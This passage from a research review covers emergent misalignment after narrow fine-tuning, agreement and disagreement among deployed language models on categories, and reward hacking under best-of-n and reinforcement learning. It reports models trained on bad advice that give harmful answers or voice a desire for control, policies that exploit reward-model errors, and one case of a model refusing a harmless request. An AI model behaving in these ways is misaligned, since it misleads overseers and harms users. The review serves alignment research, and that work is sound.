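For each pair of topics, the five models fell close to one line, even though their rates differed widely. This suggests that the models differed mainly in how thoroughly they had learned the behaviour, and much less in how far a given amount of learning spread. One exception was OLMo-3-7B, which had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medical advice, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. In the example above, a slope of 0.16 would turn the 31% into 20%. Sycophancy followed the shared line more closely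 than unsafe advice did, and it appeared on new topics about as often as on the training topic.

Two models can misbehave equally often but in different ways. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), 26.8% of the answers that a model trained on bad medical advice gave to unrelated prompts were misaligned, compared with 27.3% for a model trained on bad sports advice. These rates don't show whether the two models failed on the same prompts. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, using 8 models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in the kinds they showed. Wang and colleagues had also found that their models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.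 A broad concept learned from narrow examples can therefore cover different behaviours in different models.

### The simplest concept or an existing persona

One explanation for the broad shifts is that a model settles on the simplest concept that covers the examples. Betley and colleagues set this out for the bird names using Bayes' rule, by which the plausibility of a hypothesis H, given data D, is proportional to

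P(D | H) × P(H).

The first factor is the probability of the examples if H is true, and the second, P(H), is how plausible H was beforehand. The first factor is very low for a modern assistant, which would almost never answer only with archaic bird names. It is equally high for an assistant that always behaves as if it were in the nineteenth century and for one that does so only when asked about birds. The choice between these two therefore depends entirely on P(H), which here stands for how readily fine-tuning produces each behaviour.

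There is some evidence that fine-tuning produces broad behaviour more readily than narrow behaviour. Betley and colleagues cite a study by Edward Turner and others of models trained on malicious medical advice. A model that confined its bad behaviour to medicine needed larger weights than a broadly misaligned model to fit the examples equally well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by varying how the size of the training steps changed during training. On their larger sets of questions, when one run fitted the training data better than another, its alignment score was never more than about five points higher out of 100.

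The rival explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model acquired in pre-training, meaning a consistent pattern of behaviour like that of a character. Wang and colleagues looked for such a persona using a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text. They compared how active its features were before and after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from it made them behave better.

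*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found comparable features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. A search of a million web documents traced the features to stories about villains and domination.

These experiments show that directions with a recognisable theme can cause the behaviour. They are weaker evidence for a single evil character, because many of the ten strongest features Wang and colleagues found were about sarcasm or fiction, and different features produced different kinds of misbehaviour.

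The two explanations also overlap. Betley and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's training text included many speakers from the nineteenth century but none who spoke as if they were from that century only when naming birds. If so, a persona that is from the nineteenth century on every topic is the simpler concept for this model because the model already has it.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the persona explanation. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If fine-tuning had simply switched the model to an evil persona, one might expect malicious answers on every topic.

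For comparison, when ordinary models were told to act evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08, but it was +0.69 for one model and −0.66 for another. The second model's correlation was about as strong after fine-tuning. A persona could also be more active in some contexts than in others, which would produce the same decline with distance.

Their other results are harder to reconcile with one shared persona. A version of OLMo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model lowered the figure to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing their content roughly halved misalignment on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise reports that emergent misalignment is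 highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, which neither explanation obviously predicts.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues present contrary evidence in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which proposes that a chat model has a default persona that influences every other role it plays. They fine-tuned 120 models, each under one of 15 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), to do things such as mention goblins or flatter users. They tested whether each habit persisted under other prompts. Habits spread more widely when they were learned under a prompt whose activations were similar to the default persona's. The correlation between distance from the default and how narrowly the habit spread was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another.

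They also used unrelated web text to train a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, and then taught it sycophancy under that prompt. The gap in sycophancy between the playful prompt and other prompts shrank from 26 points to 5.6. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation. But Zhao and colleagues measured a persona by averaging activations, much as Li and colleagues measured the location of the training data. Both teams may therefore have found that behaviour spreads between inputs that a model represents similarly.

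### Experiments that could separate the two

A more direct test would be to change the pre-training text while keeping the fine-tuning examples fixed. If a broad shift depends on an existing persona, it should weaken in a model never trained on stories about villains, but it should survive if the broad concept is simpler for some other reason. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) comes close to such a test, using artificial tasks that have an aligned and a misaligned version. The researchers pre-trained four models on text in which the misaligned share ranged from 32.5% to 100%, then trained them all to behave well before fine-tuning them on narrow misaligned examples. For a hard task, misalignment in other domains rose from about 20% to 37% of its level in the training domain as the share increased. For an easy task, the share made almost no difference. Pre-training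 can therefore sometimes affect how far a concept extends, though these tasks are too simple to include anything like a character.

Another test is to put the examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. A model that infers a speaker's identity from the examples might be expected to do so from a prompt as well. The forum post *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that three open models adopted a historical figure's persona when given facts about that figure in the prompt, but that the bird names had no such effect. The main bird experiment used a different model, so the failure could be due to the choice of models rather than to prompting.

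In a comment on the bird experiment, Saarikivi suggests mixing modern-style answers to other questions into the training data, so that only the narrow concept fits the data. If that concept is harder for the model to represent, the model should need more bird examples to use the old names equally well. The number of extra examples would measure how much simpler the broad concept is. Repeating the test on models with different pre-training text would show whether the broad concept is simpler because of the personas in that text.

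## Deployed language models compared on typical and disputed cases

Only the companies that build commercial chatbots can retrain them with a new seed or different training text, but anyone can put the same question to many models and compare the answers. Because the models differ in data, architecture, size and fine-tuning all at once, these comparisons seldom reveal why two of them disagree. They do show how much the answer depends on which model someone uses.

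### Naming a tree

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 short requests, nearly all of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each request eight times, in separate conversations. The models came from more than twenty developers and ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1.

"Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, as did "hammer" for tools, and the share was 92% for both "rose" among flowers and "carrot" among vegetables. In 28 of the 96 cases, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median case the most common answer made up 58%. Agreement was lowest for virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", made up only 23%. The answers that differed from the most common one were mostly the same as each other. For example, "ketchup" was the most common condiment, and "mustard" made up 91% of the rest.

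Of all the answers given, the favourite was the most common word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 cases, which suggests that the models do not simply produce common words.

For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with a survey of US undergraduates from around 2004. In 18 of them, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students'. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The table gives some of the percentages.

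| Category | Answer | Models | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Oak | 95 | 31 |
| Fruit | Orange | 0.4 | 14 |
| Vegetable | Tomato | 0.2 | 11 |
| Occupation | Doctor | 32 | 33 |
| Country | United States | 0.2 | 66 |

Occupations and countries are the two exceptions. The difference for occupations is negligible. For countries, most of the students named their own, and a model doesn't have a home country.

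The comparison is inexact because the students listed as many members as they could and only the first item on each list counted. Each model also answered eight times, while each student answered once. But when Parikh gave every model a single vote, the gap remained, at 75% against 34% across the 14 categories with enough data. American undergraduates are a rather uniform group, so a broader sample of people would probably have varied more.

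Some developers of open models publish a copy from each stage of training, so researchers can see when the agreement appears. In OLMo 3.1 32B, 23% of answers matched the other models' favourites after pre-training, and 54% did after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from written examples of good answers. Later stages hardly changed this share. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all, so Parikh also looked at the probabilities it assigned to the six or so most popular answers in each category. The pre-trained model already ranked the overall favourite first in 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and fine-tuning did not raise this figure. The preference for oaks therefore seems to come mostly from pre-training, while fine-tuning makes the model give its preferred answer much more often.

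### Agreement about emotions

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) reports similar uniformity for emotions, which are much less concrete concepts. The researchers prepared 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. They asked eight models and 72 Americans to imagine being in a scenario and feeling the emotion it was written for, then to rate the situation on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took.

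For all 15 emotions, the models' ratings were closer to one another than were the average ratings of randomly formed groups of people. Each person rated only 30 scenarios, so a group of nine people supplied about one rating per scenario, and the groups' averages would differ by chance alone. The researchers report that their results held when they controlled for this kind of noise. Ratings from models made by the same developer were not detectably closer to each other than to those from other models.

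Each model also separated emotions more sharply than people did. A simple classifier that predicted the emotion from the ratings reached an F1 score of 0.63 to 0.80 on the models' ratings and 0.26 on people's. In OLMo 3 7B, the variety within each emotion was already low after pre-training. The separation between emotions grew most during mid-training, a later phase that used text heavy in reasoning. Fine-tuning afterwards barely changed either, but it made the model's choice of rating more decisive. This fits Parikh's finding that fine-tuning mainly strengthens preferences the model already has.

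### What the same answer leaves open

Two models could both answer "oak" every time they are asked to name a tree and still disagree about whether a palm, a hazel or a plastic Christmas tree is one. Every rule for "tree" that fits the data includes oaks, so the answer rules out none of them. Different answers are just as uninformative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese all eight times, while most models tend to name cheddar, but it would be surprising if any of them denied that both are cheeses.

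In an earlier round of the census, 44 models were asked to name an unusual fruit. Durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%. So the models' answers largely matched even for an atypical member of the category, but the question didn't test disputed cases, because durian is clearly a fruit.

The tomato is a better example of a disputed member. Hampton found that people accept it as a fruit more often than its typicality predicts. In Parikh's comparison, 11% of the students gave it as their first example of a vegetable, but the models hardly ever did. Perhaps the models classify tomatoes as fruit, as Parikh suggests, or perhaps they classify them as vegetables but still name carrots more often. To find out, a researcher would have to ask them directly whether a tomato is a vegetable.

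The emotion ratings have the same limitation, since the researchers told everyone which emotion to imagine. They also ran a version without the label and asked the models to identify the emotion. On average, the models chose an emotion other than the intended one 47% of the time. This version is closer to a test of extension, but it compares each model with the intended label and doesn't show whether the models agreed with one another.

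### Is a trampoline landscaping?

Courts regularly decide whether a disputed case falls under a word. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the question was whether "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked language models for the word's ordinary meaning and argued that they could help because they learn from a wide range of ordinary writing.

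Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this idea with 138 scenarios about insurance claims. In one, a car policy covers "accessories", and the driver claims for a satellite navigation device that was in the car during an accident. More than 1,300 people had judged the scenarios for an earlier study, with about 30 judgments on each. Purushothama and colleagues gave each scenario to 15 models, using nine phrasings of the question. One phrasing asked whether the driver was covered, "yes or no", and another reversed the options to "no or yes". Others asked whether the driver was *not* covered or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered two lettered options.

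The table shows four of the models. The first column of figures counts the scenarios in which the model answered "covered" to the plain yes-or-no question; the majority of people gave that answer in 84 scenarios. The second, calculated from the published counts, gives the chance that two randomly chosen phrasings produce opposite verdicts on the same scenario. The last gives the share of the variation in people's votes that the model's probabilities explained (R²), using whichever phrasing worked best.

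| Model | "Covered" verdicts out of 138 | Chance that rewording reverses the verdict | Fit to people's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 31% | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B, chat version | 59 | 44% | 0.52 |
| Llama 8B, chat version | 0 | 38% | 0.20 |
| Llama 1B, chat version | 138 | 55% | 0.01 |

On the plain question, the two smaller Llama models gave different answers for every scenario. The disagreement has little to do with the meaning of "landscaping" or "accessory", because neither model's answer depended on the scenario.

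GPT-4 did best. With the best possible cut-off, its probabilities predicted the majority verdict in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for a program that always answers "covered". On individual claims, it could still differ widely from people. In one about water damage, GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people favoured it.

### Disagreement between models and instability within one

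If two models give different verdicts on the trampoline, they may have different concepts of landscaping, or either might have given the other's answer if the question had been worded differently. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, give a formula that distinguishes these two explanations. They designed it to measure how ambiguous a written rule is, but it also works for models' answers to several phrasings of one question.

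Let xₖ be the share of phrasings for which model k answers "covered", x̄ the average of these shares over all the models, and s² their variance. Then

4x̄(1 − x̄) = average of 4xₖ(1 − xₖ) + 4s².

The left side is the total disagreement about a scenario. It is 0 if every verdict is the same and 1 if the verdicts split evenly. The average on the right measures how much each model's own verdicts vary, and 4s² measures how much the models differ from one another.

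Suppose one model answers "covered" for five of the nine phrasings and another does so for four. Their 18 verdicts are evenly split, so the total is 1, of which 0.99 comes from wavering within each model and 0.01 from the difference between them. If the first model had answered "covered" for all nine phrasings and the second for none, the total would still be 1, but all of it would come from the difference between the models.

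In the insurance study, models gave both verdicts across the nine phrasings in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. The term for this wavering averages 0.83 over all combinations. Since the total can't exceed 1, differences between the models account for at most 0.17. Most of the disagreement in this study therefore comes from models changing their verdicts between phrasings, and only a small part could reflect stable differences in what the models take the words to cover.

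Even the instability may have little to do with the models' concepts. A model that answered "yes" or "A" to everything would split 5–4 on every scenario, because those answers mean "covered" in five phrasings and "not covered" in four. The smallest Llama chat model split 5–4 on 129 of the 138 scenarios, as one would expect from such a habit. Four phrasings, three involving negation or disagreement and one with lettered options, produced 67% of the verdicts that went against a model's own majority. But when Purushothama and colleagues left these four out, a model's remaining verdicts on a scenario were unanimous only a third of the time. People answered just one phrasing, so it is unclear how much rewording would have swayed them.

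Wording can also change a model's answer when the prompt contains the right one. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked seven models over 60 million questions about short lists, such as whether "East" belongs to the set of hearts, clubs and spades. The models were right 98.6% of the time on average, but Llama-3.3-70B answered the "East" question correctly and then got it wrong when clubs and spades swapped places. Uncertainty about what a word covers can't explain this error, because the prompt listed the set's members.

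### Whether newer models are steadier

All 15 models in the insurance study date from 2024 or earlier, and one, GPT-2, dates from 2019. Purushothama and colleagues chose mostly models with little or no training beyond pre-training and basic instruction-following, because Newsom's argument relied on how much text models learn from. So their figures are a poor guide to how often a current chatbot would reverse its verdict.

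*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) points to much greater stability, at least for questions about values. People answered paraphrases of a question consistently about 85% of the time. One of the nine models tested did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight did so every time. Paraphrases may be easier to handle, though, than the negated questions that caused much of the trouble in the insurance study. Some of the nine models were also less consistent on other tests. A Qwen model gave the same answer to duplicate items in a personality questionnaire only 54% of the time, while people did so 73% of the time.

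A model can also be inconsistent about things that nobody disputes. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) introduces a test of 544 elementary questions, some with pictures. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test measures whether a model can answer a question and slight variations of it correctly every time. Google reports that the leading models improved significantly on the test over six months, but it also invited people to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

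If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five attempts in a row right only about 86% of the time. A single answer from each of two models is therefore weak evidence of a lasting difference between them, even when both are very capable.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by screening their questions first. *The Quine Test* (2026) started with 200 questions that each offered two options, such as a rounded figure for a headline or the exact one. The researchers put them to six models with the options in both orders, and kept a question only if at least five models each usually chose the same option regardless of order. Among the remaining questions, they favoured those on which the models differed most, and ended up with 110. Models can evidently hold stable preferences that differ from one another's. But because the researchers selected for disagreement,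 the 110 questions can't show how common it is. The questions also mostly concern what a model prefers, not what it counts as a member of a category.

### Requests that set two values against each other

The same difficulty affects the largest comparison of models on disputed requests, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (2025). Zhang, Sleight and colleagues began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had three models write, for each pair, a request that would force any answer to give up some of one value or the other. The models then wrote two more versions of each request, each from a user who clearly favoured one of the two values. In one request, a user wants a thrilling story about 14-year-olds who shoplift expensive gadgets, without any moral lesson.

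After discarding failed attempts, they had over 410,000 requests, from which they picked out a varied set of 300,000. Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and then matched every model's answer to a point on this scale. The disagreement about a request x is

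D(x) = max(SD₁, SD₂),

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the twelve scores for the two values.

Zhang and colleagues found that at least two of the models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and that most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. For closer study they kept requests with D of at least 1.5, which is the value when six models score 1 and the other six score 4. A request can also qualify because of one extreme outlier, since D is about 1.66 when eleven models score 0 and one scores 6.

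Nearly a quarter of the requests divided the models, but this isn't an estimate for ordinary conversations, because every request was written to force a choice. The formula also uses only one score per model for each value, so it can't separate disagreement between models from variation in a single model's answers across attempts.

The models also differed consistently across many requests. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. These are differences in priorities more than in concepts, since two models can agree that a story glamorises theft and that a lecture would spoil it, and still make different choices. Some differences come from outside the model. Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology that Claude 4 Sonnet accepted, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to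 a separate safety filter that Anthropic had added to Opus.

### Disagreement and the written rules

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models trained to follow the same spec would disagree most where it was unclear or contradicted itself. They gave three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the full spec and asked them to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. They flagged an answer if most of the judges considered it a breach or couldn't tell. The table gives the percentages for 1,000 requests of each kind.

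| Requests | At least one model flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 23.9 | 1.1 |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7 | 3.6 |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 82.1 | 5.1 |

The first column of figures would rise with disagreement even if the document were clear, because varied answers are more likely to include a bad one. The second column is more informative because varied answers should also be more likely to include an acceptable one, which would make it less common for all five models to be flagged on the same request. Instead, this was more common where disagreement was high. In a further sample of requests that divided OpenAI's models, the rate was 9.7% where disagreement was high and 0.7% where it was low.

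The document seems to be at fault in some of these cases. It requires models to assume that users have good intentions and also restricts dangerous information, so a model has no clearly acceptable answer to a request that could come from a researcher or a criminal. However, difficult or sensitive requests might be flagged more often in general, which would produce some of the same pattern even if the rules didn't contradict each other.

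The judges' disagreements are more direct evidence of which cases each model's concepts cover, because all three applied the same words to the same answers. Any two judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of 5,000 answers. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% and o3 flagged 36%. In one case, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied one. The answer followed the rules, according to o3, because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet considered the omission itself a failure of factual accuracy.

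This is a borderline case of "factual", and people could easily disagree about it too. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules rather than carelessness. No judge was consistently the strictest, so the judges can't have differed only in how readily they flagged answers. Dong and colleagues cite a similar figure from a 2026 study by Clifford and others, in which different interpreters of one written set of principles agreed 73% of the time.

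### Passing a concept on in words

If models reach different verdicts from the same words, a better explanation might help them agree. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can convey concepts to one another in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, using 1,270 concepts from areas such as humour, creative writing and peer review.

Each test involves two models. The sender follows a written instruction, such as to mark jokes that end with a surprise, to label a set of texts. The receiver sees the texts and labels but not the instruction, and must write an instruction that would produce the same labels. The sender then applies both instructions to new texts. The more closely the two new sets of labels match, the better the receiver has recovered the concept. Spangher and colleagues also searched for the best wording of the original instruction, so that poor wording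 would not be the cause of a failure.

They repeated this with pairs drawn from 14 models, with 1.2 billion to 73 billion weights, and plotted recovery against capability for each concept. They used simple mechanical rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark, to set a standard for success. Recovery reached this standard for 321 concepts, which often concerned a pattern in one part of a text, such as a joke's set-up and punchline. For another 884 concepts, recovery had not levelled off even with the most capable models. Many of these depended on a whole text, such as whether a story's invented world is coherent.

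The remaining 65 concepts levelled off below the standard. Many of them, such as a comedian's voice or a community's in-jokes, depended on who wrote a text and for whom. Adding examples to the instruction made almost no difference on average. GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14 models, did not reach the standard on any of the 65.

Spangher and colleagues found published measurements of human agreement for 37 of these 65 concepts, and people agreed moderately or well on 28 of them (76%). For instance, trained annotators largely agreed about whom a dark joke targets. Among the concepts that models could convey or were getting better at conveying, 679 had such measurements, and people agreed poorly on 53% of those. Human agreement on a concept is therefore not a reliable guide to whether two models will share it.

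The sender and receiver can score highly while making the same mistake. If the sender marks every long joke as surprising, the receiver can recover "long jokes" and the labels will match. The new texts also come from the same source as the old ones, so the two instructions could still give different results on an unfamiliar kind of joke. The two sets of labels can also share little information. In one check on 55 concepts, they shared 0.052 bits on average. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, that would mean matching labels on about 63% of texts, compared with 50% for guessing. When the receiver applied its own instruction instead of handing it back to the sender, the average fell to 0.040 bits.

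The grouping is also uncertain for individual concepts. When Spangher and colleagues resampled the data, 163 of the 1,270 concepts had less than a 60% chance of ending up in the same group again, although the overall sizes of the groups remained stable.

### Typical and borderline members of one category

The 95% for "oak" and the judges' 68% to 77% don't show that models agree on central cases and diverge on disputed ones, because the figures come from different models answering different questions. Naming a tree also has hundreds of possible answers, while a judge deciding whether to flag an answer has only a few, so the two percentages have different baselines.

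The insurance study comes closest to comparing the same models on clear and disputed members of the same categories, since it has people's votes on every scenario. But its correlations pool all the scenarios, so they measure how well each model follows people overall, not whether the models agree with one another on the clear claims and disagree on the disputed ones. Shani and colleagues used the lists of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg, which include many borderline members, but did not ask the models which items belonged.

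A more direct test would ask current models about the items on those lists, with questions such as "Are bookends furniture?", repeating each question several times and in several wordings. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students have already shown which items people dispute, and the formula from Dong and colleagues could separate differences between models from inconsistency within each one. Researchers would also need new items, because the lists have been in print for decades and models may have learned the published results. If the critic in the dispute about "tree" was right, the models should agree almost completely that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they should disagree about bookends more than their own inconsistency can explain.

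## What happens when a system optimises for a learned concept

A system that optimises for a concept finds its own cases by searching for whatever scores highest, whereas researchers choose the case when they ask a model whether bookends are furniture. Chatbot developers, for example, train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers to score the preferred answer higher, and then use its scores to select or improve a chatbot's answers. The reward model learns what a good answer is from fairly ordinary ones, but this search leads to answers with exceptionally high scores, which are rare in the training data.

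### How selection finds rare errors

The simplest search is best-of-n selection. The chatbot writes n answers to the same request, and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. On average, the chosen answer outscores n/(n + 1) of the answers the chatbot might have written, which is half for n = 1, 94% for n = 16 and 98.5% for n = 64.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above all the others. Someone who checked the reward model on 100 ordinary answers would probably miss the flaw. Yet best-of-64 would return a flawed answer 6% of the time, best-of-1,000 would do so 63% of the time, and best-of-10,000 almost always.

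Not all errors have this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks the answers correctly, so selection works perfectly. The effect of errors depends on how they are distributed among the high-scoring answers. If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, the quality of the chosen answer keeps rising with the number of candidates, n, though by less than its score. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve, the highest scores come mostly from error, and with enough candidates the chosen answer is no better than average. *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis of such cases by Kwa and others.

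In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers generated 60,000 summaries and deliberately altered the highest scores so that, among the top-scoring summaries, better ones scored lower. Best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, became more likely to choose a bad summary as n increased. Methods that did not always pick the top-scoring answer helped.

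Over-optimisation occurs when further search raises the reward model's score but lowers the quality of the answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that the gap between score and quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Quality often rises at first and then falls, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that it can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

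### Twenty-five reward models

Gao and colleagues studied a single reward model at a time. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) asked whether reward models with the same training would lead a search to the same answers. They pre-trained five copies of the language model T5 with different random seeds, which also determined which part of a large text collection each copy saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, again with different seeds, to make 25 reward models. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights, and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in conversation, and summarising news articles faithfully.

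The 25 models looked interchangeable on held-out examples. On Reddit summaries, the largest ones agreed with people's choices 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard deviation was never above 1.2 points for any task or model size.

The researchers then used each reward model for best-of-n selection and had the others score the answers it chose. As expected, the others gave lower scores than the selecting model, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours answers that the model overrates. More informatively, reward models from a different pre-training run gave significantly lower scores than those from the same run. Some of each model's errors therefore came from pre-training, and other models fine-tuned from the same run shared them. The gap persisted in the larger models.

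Two reward models from different pre-training runs also chose different answers out of 16 more than half the time. This alone is weak evidence of a problem, since several of the 16 might be almost equally good.

Reinforcement learning searches harder than best-of-n because it changes the language model that writes the answers. Training adjusts that model to maximise

average reward − λ × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its answers have moved from those it gave before. A small λ allows it to move a long way. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues took five summaries of each post from the model and checked whether pairs of reward models ranked them alike. Agreement fell as training continued, especially when λ was small and the reward models came from different pre-training runs. The language model had become closely fitted to the one reward model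 that trained it, and was writing summaries on which the others disagreed.

### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Suppose each model's error on an answer has a part b that all the models share and an independent part with variance v. The expected squared error of an average over m models is then

b² + v/m.

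Five models cut the independent part to a fifth but leave the shared part untouched.

Eisenstein and colleagues built groups of five reward models, called ensembles, either from five pre-training runs or from one pre-training run with five fine-tuning seeds. They used a still larger reward model to compare each chosen Reddit summary with an ordinary one from the same language model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the chosen summary won, with 3-billion-weight reward models and simple averaging.

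| Reward model used for selection | Wins |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3 |
| Five pre-training seeds | 90.0 |

Even a single reward model helped a lot at this level of optimisation. Under reinforcement learning, the judge's scores sometimes fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most with single reward models and often with ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. With ensembles from separate pre-training runs, it happened only at the smallest size.

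That judge had been trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging, so it may have shared some of their errors. When the researchers instead used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those data, as the judge, they found over-optimisation in more cases.

The ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. In the conversation task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, but the summaries they saw were much shorter than the ones training produced. In the news task, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong.

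Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extend a pattern in the same wrong way. Agreement between separately trained networks is therefore much weaker evidence that they are right about extreme cases than about ordinary ones.

Using different models as judges doesn't necessarily stop a system from exploiting their errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different developers judged answers to school mathematics problems, and the average of their judgments was the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. One of the four judges was the model being trained, which may have made the average easier to exploit.

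*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a more favourable result. If a reward model is close to the true reward on the original language model's answers, gains on one carry over to the other. The paper also derives how quickly averaging several reward models reduces the difference. The proof is consistent with the failures, because averaging brings the scores closer to the truth only if the models' errors differ.

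### What reward models inherit from pre-training

Developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning an existing language model, so its concept of a good answer may depend on which model they start from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by scoring every token in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This method is certain to find the highest-scoring single-token answer.

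Christian and colleagues describe earlier work in which one developer used the same preference data to make two reward models, one from Gemma and one from Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found a similar pattern across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. On average, the top ten answers of the Gemma-based models included five words about relationships and none about individual achievement or independence. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 words about relationships and 2.33 about individual achievement or independence. Both groups favoured relationships, so their concepts differ in emphasis and are not opposites.

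The same difference appeared in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama assigned to these words before any preference training. To see whether preference data would remove it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 preferences or more to largely close the gap between Gemma and Llama, and that did not close the gap between either of them and a third model, Qwen. In another pair of Gemma and Llama reward models, a striking gap remained after more than 630,000 preferences, though the method used to train that pair was designed to preserve features of the original model.

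Reward models can also disagree when they share a starting model and training data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten such reward models gave substantially different scores to the same answers. The gap between their scores for a preferred answer and a rejected one also varied, so the disagreement was not only that some models scored everything higher. The choice between two answers depends only on this gap.

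### How newer reward models behave under optimisation

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models in best-of-n selection with up to 405 answers. A separate reward model, which stood in for human judgment, rated the chosen answers. The standard reward model scored its own choices higher than the other two scored theirs, but the separate model rated those choices lowest.

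Better training can postpone the decline. With the method in *APLOT* (2025), quality rose over the whole tested range of n, even on 300 requests unlike the training data. More data also helps, but the gains grow slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers per request. The largest improvement in quality from selection grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

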